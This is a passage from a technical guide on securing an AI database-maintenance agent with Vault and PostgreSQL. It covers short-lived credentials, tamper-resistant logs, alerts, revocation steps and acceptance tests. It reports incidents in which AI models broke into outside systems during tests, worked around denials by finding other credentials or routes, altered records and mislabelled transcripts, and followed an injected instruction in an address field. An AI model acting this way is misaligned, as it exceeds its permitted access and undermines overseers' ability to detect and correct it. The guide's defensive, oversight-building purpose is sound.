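Suppose idx-7f2a had also started to rebuild a second index at 02:10. Vault's three entries would be the same. Someone would discover this only by comparing the database's log with the broker's, which records that the agent asked for one index. A program can make this comparison for every task. It can also report any database login without a lease and any lease without a task.

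### What session recording adds

A PAM product can record an administrator's screen while she works through it. The index agent has no screen, so the equivalent record is a transcript of everything that entered the model's context and everything the model produced, along with the model's version.

The database's log might show that the agent rebuilt the wrong index. The transcript could show that the agent had just read an instruction to do so in a customer's address field. The company could then search its other tables and its other agents' transcripts for the same text.

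Transcripts get long, and the six agencies warn that much of what agents log is repetitive or of little use for oversight. The index agent produces only about 180 transcripts and 3,600 database statements a month. A program can check all the statements, and a person can read the transcripts that set off an alert and a few others picked at random.

AI developers have far more records to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which included the fourth case, from January.

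Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review identified the same four cases as serious, and no others.

The first search failed because the list of transcripts was incomplete. A company with PAM can check its list against the vault's log, since every credential issued to an agent should have a matching transcript.

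The January case also shows that recordings may be needed for a long time. Franklin County keeps its PAM recordings for 180 days, and under that rule a transcript from January would have been gone by August. But transcripts can contain customer data and leaked passwords, so the company has to protect them as carefully as its databases for as long as it keeps them.

### What a model's stated reasons are worth

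A transcript often includes the model's stated reasons for an action. These can help an investigator decide where to look, but they don't prove why the agent acted.

In Anthropic's four cases, the instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Believing this can't fully explain why Claude attacked real systems. Anthropic tested that explanation by editing a transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that the systems were real. The model recognised that real harm was more likely, but it attacked anyway.

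The database company could run a similar test by repeating the task on a copy of the database, with and without the suspicious text in the address field. Agents vary from run to run, so it would need to repeat each version several times. If the agent rebuilt the wrong index only when the text was there, the text was probably the cause.

The agencies also recommend an alert when an agent's stated intentions differ from its behaviour. If the index agent says it will read statistics and then requests a rebuild, someone should check why. A match between intentions and behaviour is much less informative, because an agent can describe its actions accurately while following an attacker's instruction.

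### Keeping agents away from the logs

An agent that can edit logs can destroy the evidence of its own mistakes. In Anthropic's case studies of misaligned agents, one agent altered records and another mislabelled a transcript. An agent could also destroy evidence without trying to hide anything, for example by deleting old logs to make room on a full disk.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise running agents in environments where the agents have no write access to logs. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

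The database company's broker, Vault and databases can send their log entries to a separate server as events happen. The server accepts new entries but doesn't let those systems change old ones, and the agent has no account on it. If the agent writes notes about its work, they should go in a separate file, which investigators can treat as the agent's own version of events.

The transcript is harder to protect, because the agent's program normally writes it on the agent's own machine. Anyone who took over that machine could falsify it. A safer method is to pass all traffic between the program and the model through a gateway on another machine and record it there.

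### Warning signs

Unusual behaviour is easy to define for the index agent because it performs six tasks a day, with about 20 statements in each, and always runs on the same machine.

| Warning sign | When to raise an alert | What the system does at once |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated denials | At the second denial in one task | Ends the task and notifies the agent's owner |
| A request outside any open task | At the first one | Refuses it and notifies the owner |
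| Unusual volume | At more than 12 tasks in a day or 60 statements in a task | Pauses the agent and notifies the owner |
| Use from another machine | At the first attempt | Revokes all the agent's access and calls the person on duty |
| A new account or key during a task | At the first one without a matching lease | Disables it, revokes all the agent's access and calls the person on duty |

These thresholds are a starting point, and the company should adjust them after a month of records. It should count denials separately from ordinary errors. A rebuild that fails because another program has locked the table is an error, and counting it as a denial would cause false alarms on busy nights. A faulty software release might also slow many databases at once and produce more than 12 genuine tasks, but pausing the agent in that case does little harm.

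To detect use from another machine, the broker has to log the address of each client that contacts it, because Vault receives only the broker's address. The databases should report any attempt to log in from elsewhere.

The index agent is not allowed to create accounts. If an unexplained account appears during one of its tasks, a limit on the agent has failed or someone else is in the database, and either is an emergency.

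The system should act before a person reads the alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, for models under evaluation. It detects attempts to escape the test environment and unexpected internet access, blocks the flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company can be just as strict with the index agent, because an occasional false alarm would only delay a rebuild until the following night.

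### Agents that look for another route

Denials deserve attention because an agent may try to work around them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its models' behaviour on real websites and servers. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the reported behaviours were what the company calls "persistence": when Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In some cases it reached data that required a token or a fee, and in others it used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool.

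Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. "Most" refers to the behaviours in the report, so it doesn't show how often Claude tries to get around a denial, but a company should still plan for an agent that tries to.

An agent that works around a denial may not cause a second one, because the other route is open. At PocketOS, the agent's first credential didn't work, and the next one it found did. An alert that only counted denials would have counted one, and the deletion that followed would have looked ordinary and authorised. A better alert is triggered when an agent is denied and then, in the same task, uses a different credential, another target system or a tool it doesn't normally use. This requires joining logs across systems, because the denial and the workaround often happen on different ones.

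The program that runs the index agent should also handle denials differently from errors. It can return an error to the model, which may find a sensible solution. After a denial, it should stop making tool calls for that action and notify the owner, so that the model doesn't try to get around the denial. A coding agent gets denials more often and can't stop each time, so its program can offer an approved next step, such as a request to its user.

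### Revoking access, step by step

Suppose the alert about the second index turns out to be genuine. The administrator on duty should revoke the agent's access in this order:

1. **Block new credentials.** She disables the agent's identity in Vault and at the broker, and closes its open tasks. If she cancelled the current credential first, the agent could get a new one seconds later.
2. **Cancel live credentials.** She finds the agent's lease IDs in the joined logs and cancels those leases. Cancelling the broker's own Vault token would be quicker, but it could also cut off every other agent that uses the broker. If the agent could read any permanent secrets, someone has to change those on the target systems.
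3. **End open sessions.** She closes the agent's connections at the broker and then, by user name, in the database.
4. **Look for access the agent created.** This includes accounts, keys, tokens, scheduled jobs, sub-agents and new permissions for existing accounts. An attacker may have used the agent to create an account that works without it.
5. **Preserve the logs.** She stops automatic deletion and copies the logs, the transcript and any notes the agent saved for later sessions. She should also have paused the agent's container during the first step instead of deleting it, because its files may be evidence.

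The third step is necessary because databases generally check a password when a session opens, not before each statement, so an open session can outlast its lease. The company can test this beforehand by opening a session with a temporary account, cancelling the lease and trying to run another statement.

Signed tokens can cause a similar problem. If a target system checks only the signature and expiry time, it will accept a token that the login service has cancelled. Vault checks both and also looks up the agent's identity on every request. Vault's internal token lasts for only one request, so the administrator has no Vault token to cancel. Disabling the agent's identity should make Vault refuse the signed token, but this too needs a test. If Vault still accepted it, the sample token in HashiCorp's tutorial could keep working for up to a day.

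### How long containment takes

The time it takes to stop an agent has three parts:

time to containment = detection + decision + propagation

Detection lasts from the first harmful action until a person notices it or software flags it. Decision then lasts until a person orders the revocation or a rule triggers it, and propagation lasts until every system denies the agent access.

Suppose the agent starts to misbehave at 02:00. If its owner reads the logs at 08:00, thinks for 20 minutes and needs five minutes to revoke everything, containment takes more than six hours:

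360 + 20 + 5 = 385 minutes

If an alert reaches the administrator on duty after one minute and she decides within ten, it takes much less:

1 + 10 + 5 = 16 minutes

An automatic rule needs no time to decide. If detection takes ten seconds and propagation 20:

10 + 0 + 20 = 30 seconds

These figures are invented, and the company should measure its own in a drill. The agencies also recommend testing the response to a compromised agent in advance. He and Yu's broker stopped accepting cancelled certificates within 5.2 seconds, but a system that stores earlier decisions may take longer.

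Detecting a problem can take far longer than every other step, and a company that takes weeks to notice one gains almost nothing by revoking access a few minutes faster. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during a test. Fortune reported that the police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. The website had marked the tip as spam, so nobody had acted on it. Of the first three organisations that Claude broke into during the cybersecurity tests, two hadn't noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

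After 16 minutes, the index agent's original 15-minute credential would have expired unless the agent had renewed it. The administrator would mainly be blocking renewals and new credentials, and closing sessions that had outlasted the old one. Even the automatic rule, which acts in 30 seconds, would have been too slow to stop the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

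## A complete setup for a database maintenance agent, with tests

The company can now replace the index agent's administrator password. The nine steps below use HashiCorp Vault and PostgreSQL 17 or later, starting with the orders database. The fragments use made-up names and addresses. An administrator should try them on a copy of the database first, because versions differ, and should read HashiCorp's latest notice about its build systems before downloading anything. Before she begins, she should also set a date for the last step, because the old password keeps working until then.

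### 1. Register the agent

The agent gets the name index-agent, an owner, and a policy that opens one path in Vault:

```
# index-agent.hcl
path "database/creds/index-maintainer-orders" {
  capabilities = ["read"]
}
```

```
vault policy write index-agent index-agent.hcl

vault write identity/entity name="index-agent" \
  external_id="$AGENT_SUB" policies="index-agent"

vault write identity/entity-alias name="index-agent" \
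  canonical_id="$ENTITY_ID" issuer="$ISSUER" external_id="$AGENT_SUB"

vault write agent-registry/register display_name="index-agent" \
  entity_id="$ENTITY_ID" owner="dba-lead" ceiling_policies="index-agent"
```

`$AGENT_SUB` is the agent's name in the login service's tokens, `$ISSUER` is the login service's address, and `$ENTITY_ID` is the identifier that the second command returns. The same policy is both the agent's own policy and its ceiling.

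These commands follow HashiCorp's *Secure agentic workflows*, except that they require each token to include a list of permissions, which the guide's profile for the login service makes optional. The company should keep this requirement, especially because the agent's policy will give it access to 40 paths by step 8.

### 2. Create a limited database role

In PostgreSQL, a role can be a login or a group. This one is a group that the temporary accounts will join:

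```
CREATE ROLE orders_index_maintainer NOLOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO orders_index_maintainer;
GRANT MAINTAIN ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public
  TO orders_index_maintainer;
ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE app_owner IN SCHEMA public
  GRANT MAINTAIN ON TABLES TO orders_index_maintainer;
```

The last command covers tables that `app_owner`, the account that owns the company's tables, creates later.

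The administrator then has to check that the group can do the job, because databases often tie index work to ownership. In PostgreSQL, only an owner can modify or destroy an object, and nobody can grant that right separately, according to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*. Rebuilding is an exception. PostgreSQL's *REINDEX* confirms that it requires only MAINTAIN on the table. She can log in as a test member of the group and try these statements on a scratch table:

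| Statement | Expected result |
|---|---|
| `REINDEX INDEX CONCURRENTLY` | Works |
| `CREATE INDEX` | "must be owner of table" |
| `DROP INDEX` | "must be owner of index" |
| `DROP TABLE` | "must be owner of table" |
| `SELECT` from the table | "permission denied" |
| `LOCK TABLE` | Works |

The agent can therefore rebuild an index but not add a missing one or remove a useless one, so it has to propose those changes to a person. It also can't remove the unfinished index left by a failed concurrent rebuild, because only the owner can drop an index, according to PostgreSQL's *DROP INDEX*.

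The last row is a concern because MAINTAIN also covers `LOCK TABLE`. *Reintroduce MAINTAIN privilege and pg_maintain predefined role* (Bossart, 2024) includes it in the list of permitted commands. Anyone with the agent's credential could therefore lock the orders table and stop the shop, and only the broker in step 5 prevents this. An upgrade can also add commands to the privilege. *Mention REPACK in MAINTAIN privilege descriptions* (Fujii, 2026) adds `REPACK` to the list.

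The developers withdrew the MAINTAIN privilege from PostgreSQL 16, although dbi services' *PostgreSQL 16 further reducing tasks that require superuser* shows the grant working in that version. According to *un-revert the MAINTAIN privilege and the pg_maintain predefined role*, they feared that an account with the privilege could make the database run code as the table's owner. The fix makes the database use a fixed list of places to look for functions during maintenance.

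The group has "orders" in its name because it covers only that database. PostgreSQL roles belong to the whole server, as PostgreSQL's *CREATE ROLE* notes, and some of the 40 databases may share a server. If all 40 used a single group, an account created for orders could also rebuild indexes in the other databases on its server.

### 3. Configure 15-minute credentials

Vault needs its own account on the database:

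```
CREATE ROLE vault_orders LOGIN CREATEROLE PASSWORD 'first-password';
GRANT orders_index_maintainer TO vault_orders WITH ADMIN OPTION;
GRANT pg_signal_backend TO vault_orders;
GRANT SET ON PARAMETER log_statement TO vault_orders;
```

The third line lets Vault end the agent's open sessions, and the fourth lets it turn on logging for the agent's accounts. The third is broader than it should be, because it also lets Vault end other ordinary users' sessions.

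Three short files tell Vault how to create, renew and delete an account:

```
-- create.sql
CREATE ROLE "{{name}}" LOGIN PASSWORD '{{password}}'
  VALID UNTIL '{{expiration}}';
GRANT orders_index_maintainer TO "{{name}}";
ALTER ROLE "{{name}}" SET log_statement = 'all';

-- renew.sql
ALTER ROLE "{{name}}" VALID UNTIL '{{expiration}}';

-- revoke.sql
SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid) FROM pg_stat_activity
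  WHERE usename = '{{name}}';
DROP ROLE IF EXISTS "{{name}}";
```

If the administrator leaves these out, Vault uses generic statements that may not suit her database, according to HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets for database credential management*. The first command in `revoke.sql` comes from a programmer who found that connections stayed open after revocation and described the fix in *When watching a lease, it's not getting revoked*.

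She then connects Vault to the database, using the options in HashiCorp's *PostgreSQL database secrets engine*:

```
vault secrets enable database

vault write database/config/orders \
  plugin_name="postgresql-database-plugin" \
  allowed_roles="index-maintainer-orders" \
  connection_url="postgresql://{{username}}:{{password}}@orders-db:5432/orders?sslmode=verify-full" \
  username="vault_orders" password="first-password" \
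  password_authentication="scram-sha-256" \
  username_template="idx-{{unix_time}}-{{random 8}}"

vault write -force database/rotate-root/orders

vault write database/roles/index-maintainer-orders \
  db_name="orders" \
  creation_statements=@create.sql \
  renew_statements=@renew.sql \
  revocation_statements=@revoke.sql \
  default_ttl="15m" max_ttl="30m"
```

The `scram-sha-256` setting makes Vault hash each new password before sending it. Without it, Vault sends the password in plain text inside the `CREATE ROLE` command, which PostgreSQL may write to its log. The `rotate-root` command replaces Vault's initial database password with one that no person knows.

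When the 30-minute maximum runs out, Vault ends the agent's session and any rebuild still running in it. Very large tables can take many hours to index, and a concurrent rebuild takes longer than an ordinary one. An administrator should rebuild the indexes on those tables herself.

### 4. Require an open ticket

Each ticket in the task list gives the agent access to one database for two hours, starting when the task leaves the queue. Only people and the monitoring system can create tickets.

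A small service beside the broker checks that the ticket is open and names the orders database. If so, it uses the login service to get a token that identifies index-agent and permits access only to the path from step 1. The broker presents the token to Vault, so the agent never holds it, and Vault applies the agent's policy rather than the broker's. The broker's own Vault login should only allow it to renew and cancel leases.

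The token should last no more than five minutes, because Vault would still accept it after the ticket had closed.

### 5. Route sessions through the broker

The broker offers two actions, reading index statistics and rebuilding one named index. It looks the name up in the database and writes the command itself:

```
REINDEX INDEX CONCURRENTLY public.orders_by_customer;
```

Index rebuilds during working hours need the `CONCURRENTLY` option. An ordinary rebuild blocks all writes to the table. It also blocks nearly every query that reads the table, because PostgreSQL's query planner tries to lock each of the table's indexes. The broker should refuse to start a rebuild if the table already has an unfinished index or if the last rebuild took more than 25 minutes.

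These lines go at the top of `pg_hba.conf`, the file in which PostgreSQL keeps its login rules. Vault's address is 10.0.5.10 and the broker's is 10.0.5.20:

```
hostssl  orders  vault_orders              10.0.5.10/32  scram-sha-256
host     all     vault_orders              all           reject
hostssl  orders  +orders_index_maintainer  10.0.5.20/32  scram-sha-256
host     all     +orders_index_maintainer  all           reject
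```

PostgreSQL uses the first line that matches. The plus sign means every member of the group, including Vault's account, so Vault's lines have to come first. Together the four lines confine the agent's accounts to one database and one address. The change takes effect when the administrator reloads the configuration.

### 6. Turn on the logs

```
vault audit enable file file_path=/var/log/vault/audit.log
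vault write sys/config/auditing/request-headers/X-Task-ID hmac=false
vault secrets tune -audit-non-hmac-response-keys=username database
```

The second command records the ticket number that the broker sends with each request, and the third makes the temporary user name readable. Vault needs at least two log destinations, because it stops answering requests when it can't write to any.

`create.sql` already turns on full logging for the agent's accounts, which spares the company from logging every customer's query. The narrower setting `ddl` sounds sufficient but doesn't include `REINDEX`. PostgreSQL's default log lines also lack the user name, so the administrator has to add it:

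```
ALTER SYSTEM SET log_line_prefix = '%m [%p] %u@%d %h ';
ALTER SYSTEM SET log_connections = 'on';
SELECT pg_reload_conf();
```

All the logs, including the broker's, go to the separate server that the agent can't reach.

### 7. Try one database

The trial should run on a machine that has never held the old password, so that the agent can't fall back on it. The existing agent maintains the other 39 databases during the trial.

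The administrator can create a scratch table and open 20 test tickets instead of waiting for real tasks. With 180 tasks a month across 40 databases, the orders database gets an average of 4.5 a month, or about two in a two-week trial. She should confirm that each credential lasts the full 15 minutes, because the internal token behind it disappears as soon as Vault has answered the request. Then she runs the acceptance tests below.

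### 8. Extend to 40

Every database needs its own group, Vault account, template and login rules. HashiCorp warns that large organisations end up with hundreds of commands or enormous Terraform modules. Terraform can repeat the Vault part of the setup for each database, and HashiCorp has added a resource for registering agents. A person should run Terraform, not the index agent.

Two shortcuts would give the agent broader access. Replacing the 40 paths in its policy with a wildcard would also open any template that someone later gives a matching name. Granting it `pg_maintain`, a built-in role that covers every table, would let it rebuild a whole database with one command. On a shared server, it could do so in every database.

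The company can add the remaining 39 databases in three batches of 13 and run the wrong-database and forbidden-statement tests on each. Some databases may run an old version or have mostly very large tables. If the company can't give the agent a safe way to connect to one of these, it should remove the agent's access to that database, because keeping the old password for one database would keep it valid for all 40.

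### 9. Delete the old administrator password

Until this step, the company has only added a second way in. The old password still gives administrator rights on 40 databases around the clock, so standing privilege is still 28,800 database-hours a month. A thief or a misled agent that finds the password can bypass everything set up in steps 1 to 8.

The administrator first looks through a month of login records for anything else that uses the account, such as a forgotten script. On each database, she then runs:

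```
ALTER ROLE old_index_admin NOLOGIN PASSWORD NULL;
SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid) FROM pg_stat_activity
  WHERE usename = 'old_index_admin';
```

The command also blocks all logins to the account, because removing only the password would leave other ways to log in, such as a certificate. Disabling the account on each database lowers the total by 720 database-hours. After the fortieth, she tries the old password on all 40 databases and expects every attempt to fail. She then removes the copies of the password that the inventory found in configuration files and vault entries. A month later, if nothing has broken, she reassigns whatever the account owns and deletes the account.

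### The result in numbers

The agent performs 180 tasks a month and gets a 15-minute credential for each:

180 tasks × 0.25 hours = 45 database-hours

(28,800 − 45) ÷ 28,800 = 99.8% less

Nine renewals, the most the company expects, would add no more than 2.25 database-hours. Eligible privilege would be 28,800 database-hours if the agent could ask at any time. With one database open for two hours per ticket, it is much lower:

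180 tickets × 2 hours = 360 database-hours

| | Old password | New credentials, no tickets | New credentials with tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access issued | 28,800, as administrator | 45, for index maintenance | 45, for index maintenance |
| Eligible privilege | 0 | 28,800 | 360 |

The fall from 28,800 to 45 mainly concerns stolen credentials. A stolen old password worked on any database until somebody changed it, while a stolen new one works on a single database, only from the broker's address, and for 7.5 minutes on average. But an attacker who controls the broker gets each new credential as soon as Vault issues it, so theft has not become 99.8% less harmful.

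Without tickets, a misled agent could request a credential to any of the 40 databases at any hour, though only to maintain indexes, and the 45 hours barely reflect that risk. With tickets, it can request credentials to an average of 0.5 databases at any moment (360 hours ÷ 720 hours). Closing each ticket as soon as its ten-minute task ended would reduce the 360 hours to 30, but keeping it open for two hours leaves time for approval and a second attempt.

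Neither figure includes the 28,800 database-hours of Vault's own accounts, which need a separate line. All these numbers are illustrative and would vary with the length and number of a company's tasks.

### Acceptance tests

A script that uses the agent's identity should send the test requests. If the tester instead asked the model to drop a table and it refused, she would learn nothing about the database's permissions.

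| Test | What to do | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| No ticket | Close all tickets and request a rebuild | The broker refuses, and Vault's log shows no request for a credential |
| Wrong database | With a ticket for orders, request a rebuild in billing. Then try the orders token on billing's path in Vault, and the orders account on the billing database | The broker refuses, Vault returns error 403, "permission denied", and PostgreSQL rejects the login |
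| Forbidden statement | Send `DROP TABLE` and `LOCK TABLE` to the broker. Then run `DROP TABLE` on a scratch table with a temporary account from the broker's machine | The broker refuses both, and the database answers "must be owner of table" |
| Expired credential | Save a temporary password, wait 16 minutes without renewing it and log in | "password authentication failed" |
| Another machine | Use a live temporary password from a laptop, then a copy of the agent's identity document | PostgreSQL and the broker reject them, and the person on duty gets a call |
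| Leaked secrets | For one run, have the broker save the password where only the tester can read it. Search for it in the transcript, the agent's files and settings, and every log | No matches |
| Tracing | An administrator asks the agent for a rebuild. Give a colleague only the database's log line | Within ten minutes, she names the administrator, the agent and the ticket |
| Timed revocation | Start a rebuild on a large scratch table, disable the agent and cancel its leases | Within 20 seconds, the session ends, a new login fails and the broker refuses new requests |
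| PAM outage | Block the broker's route to Vault and open a ticket | The agent retries for ten minutes, returns the task to the queue, notifies its owner and tries no other credential |

PostgreSQL gives the same error for an expired password as for a wrong one, as the example in *Valid until* shows, so the tester should first log in successfully with the password before it expires. To test PostgreSQL's own expiry date, she can repeat the test with Vault cut off from the database, since Vault would normally have deleted the account by then.

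For the revocation test, one command cancels all the agent's leases on the orders database without affecting other agents:

```
vault lease revoke -prefix database/creds/index-maintainer-orders
```

Vault's response means only that the revocations are queued, so the tester should keep timing until a login fails. The interrupted rebuild will leave an unfinished index that she will need to remove.

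### Other databases and products

The agent registry requires Vault Enterprise or HashiCorp's hosted service. With the free edition, the company can give the agent an ordinary identity with the same policy and keep the register elsewhere. On Google Cloud, Vault can log in to PostgreSQL with a cloud identity instead of a stored password, but it still has the right to create accounts.

Index rights vary more between databases. In Teradata, a single privilege on a table lets a user both create and drop its indexes, according to Teradata's *INDEX Privilege*. An agent with this privilege could add a missing index without owning the table, but it could also drop one that the business depends on, so the broker would have to block that.

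Deletion also differs between databases. MySQL ties an account to the address it connects from, and IBM describes expired accounts that survived because the default deletion command didn't suit the database. The fix was to write a command that included the address. On SQL Server, an account consists of a server login and a database user. In *Issue with Vault Revocation statement dropping a db user in MS*, an administrator found that Vault had removed the login but left the user because of a misplaced semicolon. On any product, the tester should check the target system after a credential expires rather than rely on the vault's report.

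### Common faults

| Fault | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Vault can't reach the database to delete an account | "failed to revoke lease" in Vault's log | Restore the connection, cancel the lease again and check that the account has gone |
| A temporary account owns a table | The account outlives its lease | Reassign the table from within its own database, delete the account and remove the group's right to create tables |
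| A rebuild failed partway | An index marked INVALID with a name ending in `_ccnew` | An administrator drops it, and the agent tries again |
| A rebuild worked, but the old index remains | An INVALID index ending in `_ccold` | An administrator drops it |
| A rebuild makes no progress | No change in the view `pg_stat_progress_create_index` | Find the old transaction it is waiting for, and let a person decide whether to end it |
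| The agent can't rebuild indexes on new tables | "permission denied" on those tables only | Grant the group MAINTAIN on those tables, then run the last command of step 2 for the account that created them, to cover its future tables |
| Vault doesn't recognise the agent | "no alias found" | Create the alias again with the login service's address |
| Vault refuses every token that lists permissions | "permission denied" even on the right path | Correct the field names, the type or the path in the token |
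| Someone restored a server from an old backup | The old administrator password works again | Repeat step 9 on that server |

The first fault can become permanent. Vault typically gives up after six attempts, according to HashiCorp's *How to list and revoke Vault irrevocable leases by Vault lease id*, and the account then stays until a person deals with it. This command counts such leases:

```
vault read sys/leases/count type=irrevocable
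```

The fix for the second fault is easy to run in the wrong database. A user in *Vault PostgreSQL revocation fails* had configured Vault to reassign the tables before deleting the account, but the command had no effect because Vault was connected to a different database.

### Monthly review

The agent's owner can collect most of these figures from the joined logs. She should repeat the checks in step 2 after any PostgreSQL upgrade.

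| Figure | Expected | What a difference may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Database-hours issued | 30 to 47 | Rebuilds take longer, or the broker isn't cancelling leases |
| Eligible database-hours | About 360 | Tickets stay open too long |
| Credentials without a ticket | 0 | Something has bypassed the ticket check |
| Renewals | At most 9 | The TTL needs a new measurement |
| Irrevocable leases, and temporary accounts without a lease | 0 | Deletion is failing |
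| Denials that nobody has explained | 0 | The agent is misled or has the wrong settings |
| Test requests that approvers let through | 0 | Approvers have stopped reading, or the display is poor |
| Registered agents without an owner or past their end date | 0 | Nobody is looking after them |
| Time to revoke access in the latest drill | At most 20 seconds | Sessions or tokens outlive the revocation |
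| Databases that accept the old administrator password | 0 of 40 | Someone has restored a backup or turned the account back on |
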